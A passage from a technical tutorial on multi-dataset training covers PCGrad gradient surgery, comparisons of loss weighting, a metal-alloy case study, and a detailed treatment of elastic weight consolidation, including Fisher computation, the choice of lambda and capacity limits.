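2. Take one dataset's gradient and compare it with each of the others in random order.
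3. If the dot product is negative, subtract the part that points against the other gradient. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Do the same for every dataset, add up the edited gradients, and pass the sum to the usual optimiser.

Step 3 replaces $g_A$ with

$$g_A - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B .$$

For example, if $g_A=(1,0)$ and $g_B=(-0.5,1)$, their dot product is −0.5, so they conflict. The edited $g_A$ is $(1,0)+0.4\,(-0.5,1)=(0.8,0.4)$, which is perpendicular to $g_B$. The edited $g_B$ is $(-0.5,1)+0.5\,(1,0)=(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_A$. The edited gradients sum to (0.8, 1.4), whereas the original gradients sum to (0.5, 1).

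To first order, and with learning rate $\eta$, the plain step lowers A's loss by $0.5\eta$ and B's by $0.75\eta$. The PCGrad step lowers them by more, $0.8\eta$ and $1.0\eta$, but it is also 44% longer. Shortened to the length of the plain step, it lowers A's loss by about $0.55\eta$ and B's by $0.69\eta$, which is better for A and worse for B than the plain step.

With two datasets, PCGrad is a form of loss weighting. The edited sum (0.8, 1.4) equals $1.5\,g_A+1.4\,g_B$. In general, when two gradients conflict at angle $\phi$, PCGrad multiplies $g_A$ by $1+|\cos\phi|\,\lVert g_B\rVert/\lVert g_A\rVert$, and $g_B$ by the same expression with A and B exchanged. The shorter gradient gets the larger multiplier, so PCGrad protects a dataset that the other would otherwise dominate. It recalculates the weights at every step.

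PCGrad can also stall when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If $g_A=(3,0)$ and $g_B=(-1,0)$, their plain sum is (2, 0) and training would continue, but PCGrad changes both gradients to zero. For two convex losses and a small enough learning rate, Yu and colleagues proved that PCGrad reaches either the best total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They argued that the noise in random batches makes exact opposition unlikely in practice. They also reported large gains, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards.

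### Does surgery beat well-chosen weights?

In 2022, Xin and colleagues argued that PCGrad and similar methods do no better than well-tuned fixed weights. They trained networks to translate from English into French and a second language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They kept the networks small to increase interference and give the special methods a better chance. For each language pair, they trained 54 networks, one for each combination of nine fixed sampling shares, from 10% to 90% French, and six learning rates. They then plotted one language's loss against the other's and found the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one loss without doing worse on the other.

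PCGrad and four other methods did no better than the best trade-offs between languages that fixed shares had already achieved. In most runs, the weights they implicitly gave each language hardly changed. Giving Romanian a fixed 30% share beat every method on both languages, because the methods stayed close to equal weights and overfitted the Romanian data.

Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, published error rates ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for a plain weighted sum and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad. In their own tests, the two methods had error rates of 9.23% and 9.35%. They also found that searching only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so running several seeds would not reveal that a baseline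 was poorly tuned. They left open whether their findings apply to reinforcement learning, where PCGrad had its largest reported gains.

More recent comparisons mostly support them. Guo and colleagues tested a dozen methods on two image datasets with several tasks per image. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on three datasets, including NuScenes, a large driving dataset. The table gives the average percentage change from single-task networks, where positive numbers are better.

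| Study and dataset | Equal weights | PCGrad | Searched fixed weights | Weights from gradient lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, NYUD-v2 (rooms) | −2.93 | −2.90 | −0.15 | +0.37 |
| Guo and colleagues, PASCAL-Context (photographs) | −4.04 | −3.41 | −2.64 | −2.38 |
| Yang and colleagues, NYUv2 (rooms) | −0.97 | +1.04 | +6.73 | +5.85 |
| Yang and colleagues, CityScapes (streets) | −10.62 | −10.07 | +1.42 | −0.20 |
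| Yang and colleagues, NuScenes (driving) | −1.14 | −4.41 | +0.44 | −0.65 |

Searched weights beat PCGrad in every row. Some of the lead in the last three rows may come from reporting the best of 20 trials for the searched weights. A few newer methods did better than the search. NashMTL, which treats the choice of step as a bargaining problem, beat it slightly on both datasets that Guo and colleagues used. But their search covered only a coarse set of weights, so a finer search might have matched NashMTL.

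The last column is the more useful development, because it avoids most of the cost of a search. Guo and colleagues noticed that, in the best-performing runs on the room images, the tasks' gradients converged to similar lengths, whereas the angles between them gave no clear clue. They therefore set each weight to

$$w_i = \frac{\lVert\sum_j g_j\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

and updated it throughout training, using only the last shared layer. For NYUD-v2, their search had chosen weights of 1, 1, 2 and 50 for four tasks. The formula averaged 1.2, 2.5, 4.0 and 114, a similar pattern without the search.

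Yang and colleagues choose the weights during the first fifth of training and then fix them. Every 50 steps they calculate the weights that would have made the gradient lengths most equal over those steps, and average the last ten results. On CityScapes this took 0.20 seconds per step, about the same as plain training, while PCGrad took 0.42. A variant that also accounts for the angles between gradients did slightly better on the two street datasets (+0.03 and +0.37). A reasonable procedure is to start with weights based on gradient lengths and then try a few values on either side.

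### What fixed weights cannot reach

Some trade-offs cannot be reached with any fixed loss weights. Suppose a network can reach only three pairs of losses on A and B: (0, 1), (1, 0) and a balanced (0.6, 0.6). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the balanced pair always has a weighted sum of 0.6. The lower of the other two sums is at most 0.5, so minimising the weighted sum never selects the balanced pair. If the losses were convex, every point on the Pareto front could be reached with some choice of weights, but neural network losses are not convex.

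*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) works out when the problem arises in a two-layer linear network with one shared layer and a separate output for each of $k$ tasks. If the shared layer has at least $k$ units, every task can reach its own optimum at once, and any weights work. If it has fewer, the tasks compete. The paper gives the exact conditions under which fixed weights can reach the whole front in the two extreme cases, where the shared layer has one unit or $k-1$ units. When the tasks are unrelated, the chance of meeting the one-unit condition shrinks roughly as $2^{-k^2}$.

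In one experiment, networks with a single shared unit were trained to predict the forces at three joints of a robot arm. Out of 100,000 random ways of weighting the three losses, nearly all gave networks that did well on one or two joints and poorly on the rest. MGDA, a method that looks for steps that lower every loss together, found a balanced solution that none of the weightings had reached.

Hu and colleagues stress that this result is compatible with the experiments of Xin and colleagues. The theory covers linear networks with a very narrow shared layer and identical inputs for all tasks, and it does not explain why fixed weights work so well in large networks. MGDA did badly in large networks, and Guo and colleagues found it the worst method of all on PASCAL-Context, at −7.19%. The theory is most relevant to a small shared network in which every choice of weights sacrifices performance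 on some dataset, and the first remedy it suggests is a wider shared layer.

### More capacity, or separate networks

Making a network larger can improve its results on every dataset at once, whereas changing the weight given to each dataset only improves some results while worsening others. Xin and colleagues made their translation network two, three and four times as deep, and each increase moved the whole Pareto front, so both languages could improve together. The deepest network had 187 million parameters, compared with 120 million in the original. It trained at 5.5 steps per second, faster than the original's 4.8 when computing a separate gradient for each language. At least in that case, extra layers were a better use of computing time than gradient surgery.

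A larger network also narrowed the gap to single-task training in the tests by Guo and colleagues. On NYUD-v2 with equal weights, joint training lowered average performance by 2.93% with an 18-layer network and 0.22% with a 50-layer one, compared with single-task networks of the same size. Better pretraining was less helpful. It raised all the scores, but none of the seven pretrained models they tried did better on average when trained jointly than when fine-tuned separately for each task.

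Too little capacity and poor sampling can be mistaken for each other. Patil and colleagues found that a robot-control network with 3.1 million weights failed on almost every task at $T=1$ but learned some of them with the rising temperature. Trying better sampling first makes sense because it takes less compute than training a larger network.

If a dataset still falls short of its baseline, it may be better to train it separately or with a few compatible datasets. Testing every possible grouping soon becomes impractical, since ten datasets have 1,023 possible subsets. Fifty and colleagues designed their measure of how a training step on one task changes the other tasks' losses so that researchers can propose groups after a single joint run. They still have to train the proposed groups and compare them with the baselines. Splitting the datasets also means maintaining several networks, and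 small datasets lose any benefit they got from the datasets they no longer train with.

### The metal-alloy study

*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* tried many of these remedies on the same data: 52,388 samples for resistivity, 800 for hardness and 840 for glass-forming ability, from largely separate sets of alloys. In its network, two shared layers feed a separate output branch for each property. In the main experiment, joint training lowered R² for resistivity from 0.897 to 0.842 and R² for hardness to 0.724.

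The study attributes the harm to the imbalance in size and to a mismatch between the physical laws behind the properties, with gradients misaligned by 66–75°. Those angles come from simplified formulas, and even gradients 75° apart would still point partly in the same direction. The measured gradients were close to perpendicular on average.

The loss weights may have caused much of the damage. The study gave hardness a weight of 65 to make up for its small dataset. But its formula for each property's loss already averages over only the examples in the batch that have a label for that property. About 38% of batches of 32 contain a hardness example, so if the code applies the formula to each batch, hardness gets an average weight of $0.38\times65\approx25$ times that of resistivity. That would correct for the imbalance twice, and in infrequent, large steps. The study reports that the large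 weights made training unstable.

Other results in the study fit this explanation. With a weight of 10, the joint network scored 0.874 for resistivity and 0.761 for hardness, both better than before. In a later experiment, joint training on the same three properties matched the resistivity baseline of 0.897. Cutting the resistivity data to 1,000 samples improved the hardness score, as expected if resistivity had dominated training. But it also raised the number of hardness examples from one in every two batches to about ten per batch, so the improvement could instead have come from less noisy gradients.

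The study tested its remedies against the joint network with the milder weights.

| Training | Resistivity (R²) | Hardness (R²) | Glass-forming (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-dataset baselines | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.703 |
| Joint, weight 10 | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Joint with GradNorm | 0.873 | 0.786 | 0.744 |
| Joint with PCGrad | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.701 |
| Joint with GradNorm and label smoothing | 0.894 | 0.789 | 0.750 |

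GradNorm adjusts the weights during training to balance the gradient lengths. Label smoothing here means giving extra weight to examples with rare values. PCGrad improved hardness predictions the most and worsened resistivity predictions the most, as one would expect if hardness had the shorter gradient. The study also tested giving each property its own copy of the shared layers, with a penalty on differences between the copies. With a weak penalty, this raised the hardness score from 0.735 to 0.764 and cut the largest hardness error by 37%, while the resistivity score fell from 0.875 to 0.868.

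These figures should be read with caution. Label smoothing and a different technique called Balanced MSE gave identical results to three decimals for all three properties, both alone and combined with PCGrad, which suggests that some settings never took effect. The hardness baseline was also weaker than it could have been. In a separate test of pretraining, a network trained on hardness alone scored 0.868, higher than PCGrad's 0.855 and about equal to the best joint result, 0.866 with 5,000 resistivity samples. Joint training never clearly beat the best separate network for hardness or resistivity. Only the glass-forming prediction improved, so separate networks are the better choice for the other two.

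## Elastic weight consolidation: derivation, procedure and settings

Joint training works only while every dataset is available. Privacy rules or storage limits may require deleting dataset A before B arrives, and then adjusting the sampling or loss weights can't help. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the missing data with a penalty on changing the network's weights. The penalty is stronger for weights that A's loss is more sensitive to.

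### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Training a classifier usually means minimising $-\log p(D\mid\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct labels in dataset $D$. If A and B are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}.$$

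Joint training looks for the weights that maximise the left side. On the right, the first term is B's loss with the sign reversed. A's data enters only through the second term, the posterior, which describes how probable each setting of the weights is given A. The equation is exact, so joint training would not need A's data if we kept the exact posterior. But the posterior is a function of every weight, and nobody can store it exactly for a large network.

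Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, goes through the three approximations that Kirkpatrick and colleagues make instead. The first is the Laplace approximation. It expands $-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$ to second order around $\theta^*$, the weights at the end of training on A. The slope is zero there, which leaves

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta^*)+\text{constant}.$$

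This treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$, with the Hessian $H$ as its precision (the inverse of its covariance).

The second approximation replaces $H$ with $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of examples in A and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. (A prior on the weights, such as ordinary weight decay, would add a constant to each diagonal entry, but EWC ignores it.) The third keeps only the diagonal of $F$, because a full matrix for 7 billion weights would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The loss for training on B is then

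$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2 .$$

The strength $\lambda$ replaces $N_A$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues left it adjustable, and Huszár explains that this is useful because the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow when data are limited. If $L_B$ is an average over $N_B$ examples, as in most software, dividing through by $N_B$ gives a theoretical value of $\lambda=N_A/N_B$, or 1 for datasets of equal size.

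Each diagonal entry of the Fisher information is an average squared gradient:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\theta^*)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

Here $x$ runs over A's inputs, while $y$ is drawn from the network's predicted probabilities, not from A's labels. A classifier with a single weight $w$ and two classes shows why squared gradients can substitute for curvature. If it gives class 1 the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-wx})$, the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ is $(1-p)x$ for class 1 and $-px$ for class 0. Averaging the squares, weighted by the probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, gives $p(1-p)x^2$, which is the second derivative of the loss. In a deep network the two are only approximately equal, and the approximation is best when the network predicts A's labels almost perfectly.

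### The procedure

1. Train on A until the loss stops falling, and save a copy of the weights, $\theta^*$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run through A's examples. For each one, compute the gradient of the log-probability of a label, square every component, and average the squares over the examples. The result is $F$.
3. Save $F$. A's training data is no longer necessary, although a small validation set from A will help in choosing $\lambda$.
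4. Train on B with the usual optimiser, adding $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)$ to the gradient of each weight.
5. After B, compute a Fisher diagonal on B's data at the new weights, add it to the stored one, and replace $\theta^*$ with the new weights. Continue with the next dataset.

Weights that belong only to B, such as a new output layer, have no Fisher value from A and move freely.

In the two-weight example, training on A ended at (1, 0), and A's curvatures of 10 and 0.1 serve as the Fisher values. The penalty has no slope at its centre, so the first step on B is the same as in plain training and, with $\eta=0.1$, leads to (1.2, 0.2). There, B's gradient is −1.6 for both weights. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty adds 2 to the gradient for $w_1$ but only 0.02 for $w_2$, so the second step moves $w_1$ back to 1.16 and $w_2$ forward to 0.358. Training ends near (1.02, 1.80), the same point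 as joint training.

| Penalty | $L_A$ | $L_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform, 5.05 on each weight | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.194 | 0.0002 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | 0.164 | 0.016 |
| EWC, $\lambda=10$ | 0.050 | 0.495 |
| EWC, $\lambda=100$ | 0.002 | 1.65 |

EWC matches joint training exactly at $\lambda=1$ because A's loss is quadratic with a diagonal Hessian, which makes the penalty equal to A's loss. The uniform penalty of 5.05 is the average of the two curvatures, and no other uniform penalty gives a lower total loss.

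The table shows results after training has converged, so it leaves out two practical problems. With a very small $\lambda$, the weights first move quickly to (2, 1), as in plain training, and then move slowly along the line of perfect fits to B. At $\lambda=0.001$ and $\eta=0.1$, this second stage takes thousands of steps, and stopping early would leave A's loss near 5. A large $\lambda$ can make training unstable, because gradient descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. At $\lambda=10$, the penalty raises that curvature to about 101, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.02.

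### What the diagonal misses

The Fisher diagonal describes what happens when one weight moves alone. Suppose A's loss depends only on the sum of two weights, and B's only on their difference:

$$L_A=5\,(d_1+d_2)^2,\qquad L_B=\tfrac12\,(d_1-d_2-2)^2,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes in the weights since training on A. Moving to (1, −1) fits both datasets perfectly. But changing either weight alone would raise A's loss sharply, so both diagonal entries are 10. With $\lambda=1$, EWC stops at (1/6, −1/6), where B's loss is 1.39. Protecting A costs nothing here, and yet the penalty blocks most of the learning on B.

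The diagonal penalty can also underestimate the increase in A's loss. If both weights rise by $d$, A's loss rises by $20d^2$, but the penalty is only $10d^2$. With $n$ weights that act together like this, the increase in loss is $n$ times the penalty.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured the error of the diagonal approximation in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model was small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. The diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0 at every noise level, which means that nearly all of the matrix lay off the diagonal. The gradients of different examples mostly pointed along one line, especially at high noise, so a matrix built from that single direction approximated the full matrix much better than the diagonal did at middle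 and high noise levels.

Their rank-1 penalty uses the average gradient $\mu$ over A's examples:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\bigl(\mu^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*)\bigr)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu^{\top}g)^2\bigr]}{\lVert\mu\rVert^4},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of one example. It takes no more memory than a diagonal, and it leaves every direction perpendicular to $\mu$ free. It does depend on some average gradient remaining after training on A, because at an exact minimum $\mu$ would be zero.

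They then trained larger diffusion models on a few image classes at a time, with and without replaying images from the previous model. The table gives the final FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

| Training | MNIST (5 stages) | ImageNet (20 stages) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC | 62.2 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 65.2 | 74.3 |
| Replay | 10.1 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal EWC | 14.3 | 73.8 |
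| Replay and rank-1 EWC | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| All classes together | 2.6 | 11.7 |

Neither the rank-1 nor the diagonal version of EWC worked well alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the good weights for different classes were so far apart that no weights close to the old ones suited the new images. If so, no penalty around the old weights can fix the problem, however good its Fisher matrix is. Once replay had drawn the solutions together, the rank-1 version helped, while the diagonal version made results slightly worse than replay alone. The comparison may be unfair to the diagonal version because Wang and colleagues report only one $\lambda$, 15,000, and the best value can depend heavily on how one computes the Fisher matrix.

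### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each task they shuffled the pixels of every image in a new fixed order, so all the tasks were equally hard but needed different weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three tasks in turn, for 20 epochs each. With plain training, the network forgot more of the first task with each later one. With EWC, the network kept its performance on the old tasks and, unlike the network with a uniform penalty, also learned each new one well.

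"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also compared EWC, on a longer sequence of tasks, with dropout, which switches off random units during training and had been one of the better defences against forgetting. It tuned dropout by searching 50 combinations of settings and used early stopping based on the validation error over all tasks so far. Even so, dropout failed to cope with more than a few tasks, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

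"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also measures how much the tasks rely on the same weights. With each task's Fisher values scaled to sum to 1, the overlap for diagonal matrices is $\sum_i\sqrt{F_{1,i}F_{2,i}}$. It is 1 if two tasks depend on the same weights in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. When only an 8×8 patch in the middle of the image was shuffled, the overlap was high in every layer. When the patch was 26×26, nearly the whole image, the overlap was low in the early layers but still high near the output, where both tasks classify the same ten digits.

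The second test was on Atari video games. Each run used ten games from a pool of 19 that a separate network could learn to play at human level. The network played the games in random order, with returns to earlier ones. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never retained more than one game. With EWC, the network learned several games, but its total was lower than that of ten separate networks.

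Besides the penalty, the Atari system protected against forgetting with a few game-specific parameters in each layer, a separate model that identified the game being played, and a short-term replay buffer for each game. The Fisher values came from 100 batches, $\lambda$ was 400, and the penalty for each game applied only after 20 million frames of that game. Supplying the true game label improved the total score only modestly, so errors in recognising games were not the main problem.

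One experiment tested whether the diagonal Fisher values identify important weights by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than the same amount spread evenly, so the diagonal did identify important weights. Noise restricted to weights whose Fisher values implied no effect at all should have been harmless, but it did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low values. Some of these supposedly irrelevant weights therefore did matter, and EWC would have left them unprotected.

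### Ways of computing the Fisher

The original paper doesn't explain how to compute the Fisher values, and it came without code. Later programmers filled the gap in different ways. The comparison by van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, covers five versions:

- **Exact:** compute a gradient for every possible label of every example, and weight the squares by the predicted probabilities.
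- **Exact on a subset:** do the same for 500 random examples.
- **Sampled:** draw one label per example from the predicted probabilities.
- **Empirical:** use only the correct label of each example.
- **Batch-averaged:** use the correct labels, but average the gradient over a batch of 128 before squaring it.

Each test divided an image dataset into five tasks of two classes, with a separate output layer for each task. The table gives the average final accuracy over 30 runs, with the best $\lambda$ for each version.

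| Version | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batch-averaged | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No EWC | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

Any version of the Fisher is far better than none. The exact Fisher scores 1.6 points higher than the empirical one on CIFAR-10, but each score has a standard error of about 0.7, so the difference is only suggestive. Computing the exact Fisher on 500 examples takes about as little time as batch averaging and scores at least as well on the harder test. Van de Ven therefore recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples when computing time is short.

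The versions differ far more in the $\lambda$ they need. On Split MNIST, the best value for the batch-averaged version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Most of that difference arises because the gradients of individual examples largely cancel by the end of training on A, and averaging 128 independent gradients centred on zero makes the expected square 128 times smaller. Copying $\lambda$ from a paper that computed the Fisher differently can therefore leave a network almost unprotected or almost frozen. Batch averaging is probably the most common version, since Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular libraries for sequential training, both use it.

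The Fisher computation can even be skipped if the network is trained with the Adam optimiser, which already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient to scale its steps. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) uses this average in place of the Fisher. Unlike the empirical Fisher, Adam squares the gradient after averaging it over the batch. With the usual setting, it also averages over roughly the last thousand steps, so some of the gradients belong to slightly older weights. To correct the scale, the paper suggests multiplying $\lambda$ by the number of examples in the original Fisher computation and then searching around that value.

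| Source of the penalty | Split MNIST (%) | Permuted MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 99.59 | 94.55 | 75.96 |
| Adam's average, rescaled | 98.59 | 94.47 | 75.30 |
| Adam's average, not rescaled | 98.85 | 92.05 | 61.53 |

The paper's text describes the recycled values as slightly better than the Fisher for EWC, but in this table they are slightly worse on all three benchmarks. The difference is small either way, and loading Adam's values took less than a second, compared with about 1,250 seconds to compute the Fisher. The method needs the optimiser's state from the end of training on A, which people rarely include when they release trained networks.

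Li and colleagues tested EWC only where the network is told which task each input belongs to, because EWC had performed poorly without this information in earlier work. The high scores in both tables depend on it.

### Confident predictions and weak protection

A network that has learned A well gives the correct class a high probability on most of A's examples, and these examples add very little to the Fisher. In the one-weight classifier, an example with a probability of 0.99 for the correct class adds $0.0099x^2$ to the exact Fisher and only $(1-0.99)^2x^2=0.0001x^2$ to the empirical one. A mislabelled example whose label gets a probability of only 0.01 adds $0.98x^2$ to the empirical Fisher, as much as 9,801 well-learned examples with inputs of the same magnitude.

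Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame this effect for much of EWC's poor record. The small values are accurate near the old weights, where the loss on a confident example is flat and a small change does no harm. But training on B may carry the weights well beyond this flat region, where the second-order expansion no longer holds. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, likewise argues that the network can still forget an example whose loss is currently small.

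Liu and Chang remedy this by reversing the signs of the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, when computing the Fisher. In the two-class case, a probability of 0.99 for the correct class becomes 0.01, so the example contributes $0.98x^2$ instead of $0.0001x^2$. Training still uses the ordinary logits.

Wiest instead divides each example's contribution by the squared length of its gradient at the network's output:

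$$F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{g_{n,i}^2}{\lVert r_n\rVert^2+\tau}.$$

Here $g_{n,i}$ is the gradient for weight $i$ on example $n$, and $r_n$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The constant $\tau$, set at 1% of the median $\lVert r_n\rVert^2$, prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\tau$, every example in the one-weight classifier now contributes $x^2$, whether the network's prediction is confident, uncertain or wrong. The method also works for non-classification losses.

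Wiest compared the versions on several kinds of data.

| Benchmark | Plain training | EWC | Logit reversal | Normalised EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (image classes, accuracy %) | 29.0 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 63.3 |
| TRACE (language tasks, score %) | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| VOC 15–5 (labelling pixels, overlap %) | 9.2 | 9.5 | 30.8 | 46.8 |

Ordinary EWC barely helped the pixel-labelling network, but both remedies helped it a great deal. Logit reversal did worse than ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R, although Liu and Chang report clear gains on their own image benchmarks. These figures use each method's best configuration, so they overstate the performance of all of them. In a stricter test, Wiest chose $\lambda$ on validation data and used the test set once. Normalising then gained 2.00 points on ImageNet-R over ten orders of the classes (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07) and made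 no clear difference on TRACE. Normalisation takes little compute, so it is worth trying whenever ordinary EWC protects a well-trained network badly.

### Choosing λ

Published values of $\lambda$ are mostly far above the theoretical $N_A/N_B$. Besides the 400 for Atari and the 15,000 for diffusion models, *NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) used 500 for shuffled digits, 2,000 for rotated digits and 5,000 for pairs of digits, all with the same kind of small network. Tiny Fisher values from confident predictions probably account for part of the excess. Another part comes from how the Fisher is scaled. *NORACL* multiplies each new Fisher by 0.1 before adding it to a running average, so its $\lambda$ of 500 acts like 50 after the first task.

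Because $\lambda$ has no reliable default, the only safe way to choose it is to search widely spaced values, such as powers of ten, and then search more finely. Each run needs validation scores for both A and B. If A's score falls, $\lambda$ is too small, or training on B stopped before the penalty had time to pull the weights back. If B's training loss levels off above its single-dataset baseline while A's score holds steady, $\lambda$ is too large. If every value gives poor results on one dataset or the other, the problem is the Fisher estimate or the size of the network, and more tuning won't help.

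Tuning $\lambda$ is awkward if no data from A survives. Huszár points out that the penalty can serve as a rough estimate of how much A's loss has risen. This estimate should use the theoretical multiplier, not the tuned $\lambda$. It has all the faults of the diagonal approximation, so even a few hundred saved validation examples are a much better guide.

A high $\lambda$ may also require a lower learning rate, for the reason shown in the two-weight example. Raghunathan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for the first task and 0.005 for later ones, and also capped the length of the gradient.

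### One anchor or several

With three or more datasets, Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe a separate penalty for each earlier dataset, centred on the weights at the end of training on it. Huszár argues for a single penalty, centred on the weights at the end of training on the most recent earlier dataset, with the Fisher values of all earlier datasets added together.

An example with one weight shows how a single combined penalty differs from a separate penalty for each earlier dataset. Suppose the losses on A, B and C are $\tfrac12\theta^2$, $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$, so every Fisher value is 1 and joint training ends at the average, 2. Training on A ends at 0, and training on B with EWC then ends at 1, halfway between the two optima. For C, the single penalty has stiffness 2 and is centred on 1, and training ends at 2, the same as joint training. Two separate penalties,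 centred on 0 and 1, give 1.67 instead, because the penalty around 1 already includes the influence of A and the penalty around 0 counts it again.

Huszár notes that tuning a separate $\lambda$ for each dataset can hide this bias by giving later datasets more weight. The single penalty, used in the procedure above, is still simpler. The one advantage of separate penalties is that if an old dataset becomes available again, training on it can replace its penalty. Huszár gives a formula for centres that avoid the double counting. In the one-weight example, it puts B's centre at $(2\times1-1\times0)/1=2$, B's own optimum.

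The single penalty requires storing two extra values per weight, the anchor and the Fisher value, however many datasets there are. For 7 billion weights at 32 bits, each set of values takes 28 GB, so EWC needs 56 GB on top of the usual training memory. Reusing Adam's squared gradients doesn't reduce this, because EWC needs the values from A and Adam overwrites them during training on B. Storing separate penalties would add 56 GB per dataset, but a sum of diagonal quadratic penalties can always be stored as a single one, with one stiffness and one centre per weight.

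### Less room for each new dataset

Every dataset adds to the Fisher values, so the penalty for changing the weights grows and later datasets can change them less. Raghunathan and colleagues work this out for a simple case, following a derivation from the supplement to the original EWC paper. In each task, the network learns to link one random pattern to one of two outcomes. A fixed random layer turns the pattern into $M$ features, scaled so that their squares sum to about 1, and only the output weights are trained.

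Each task then adds $1/M$ to the Fisher value of every output weight, which makes the total stiffness $t/M$ at task $t$. Let $x$ be the features of the new pattern, $y$ its outcome and $W$ the output weights. The best new weights minimise

$$\tfrac12\,(Wx-y)^2+\tfrac12\,\frac{t}{M}\,\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 .$$

The solution moves the weights along $x$ and removes only a fraction of the network's error on the new pattern:

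$$\frac{1}{1+t/M}.$$

With 100 features, that is 91% of the error at task 10, 50% at task 100 and 9% at task 1,000. Once $t$ is much larger than $M$, the fraction falls in proportion to $1/t$. A larger network only delays the decline. Lowering $\lambda$ would let the network fit new patterns more closely, but it would also overwrite more of the old ones.

For real networks, Raghunathan and colleagues count the weights that are still free to change by summing $1/(1+\lambda F_i)$ over all weights. A weight with no penalty counts as 1 and a fully protected weight as 0. In the two-weight example with $\lambda=1$, the count after training on A is $1/11+10/11=1$, equivalent to one free weight out of two. The count is only a rough guide because it doesn't measure how useful the free weights are for the next dataset.

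They tracked the number of free weights while small networks learned 50 versions of the digits with shuffled pixels. Both this number and average accuracy fell throughout. A network that began with 32 units in each of its two layers and added units when its existing ones were in demand did best, but still finished at only about 48% accuracy. In a run of 100 tasks, every fixed-size network they tried kept losing free weights, the smaller ones sooner. These experiments use a running average of the Fisher values, which eventually levels off, so the $1/t$ law does not apply exactly.

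How quickly a network runs out of capacity depends on how different the datasets are. After training with EWC on ten shuffled versions of the digits, average accuracy was 42% for a two-layer network with 12,900 weights, 57% with 26,400 and 73% with 54,900. After five tasks that each separated one pair of digits, networks of the same three sizes all scored between 71% and 73%, because the tasks could share most of their features. Accuracy also stayed at about 85% when a frozen, pretrained image network supplied the features and the trainable part grew from 82,000 to 1.5 million weights.

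## Other penalties, replay and added parameters

EWC reduces each old dataset to one importance value per weight, and its penalty grows as those values add up. Other methods compute the importance values differently, keep the network's outputs stable instead of its weights, or store some of the old examples. Still others avoid interference by giving each new dataset its own weights.

### Synaptic intelligence

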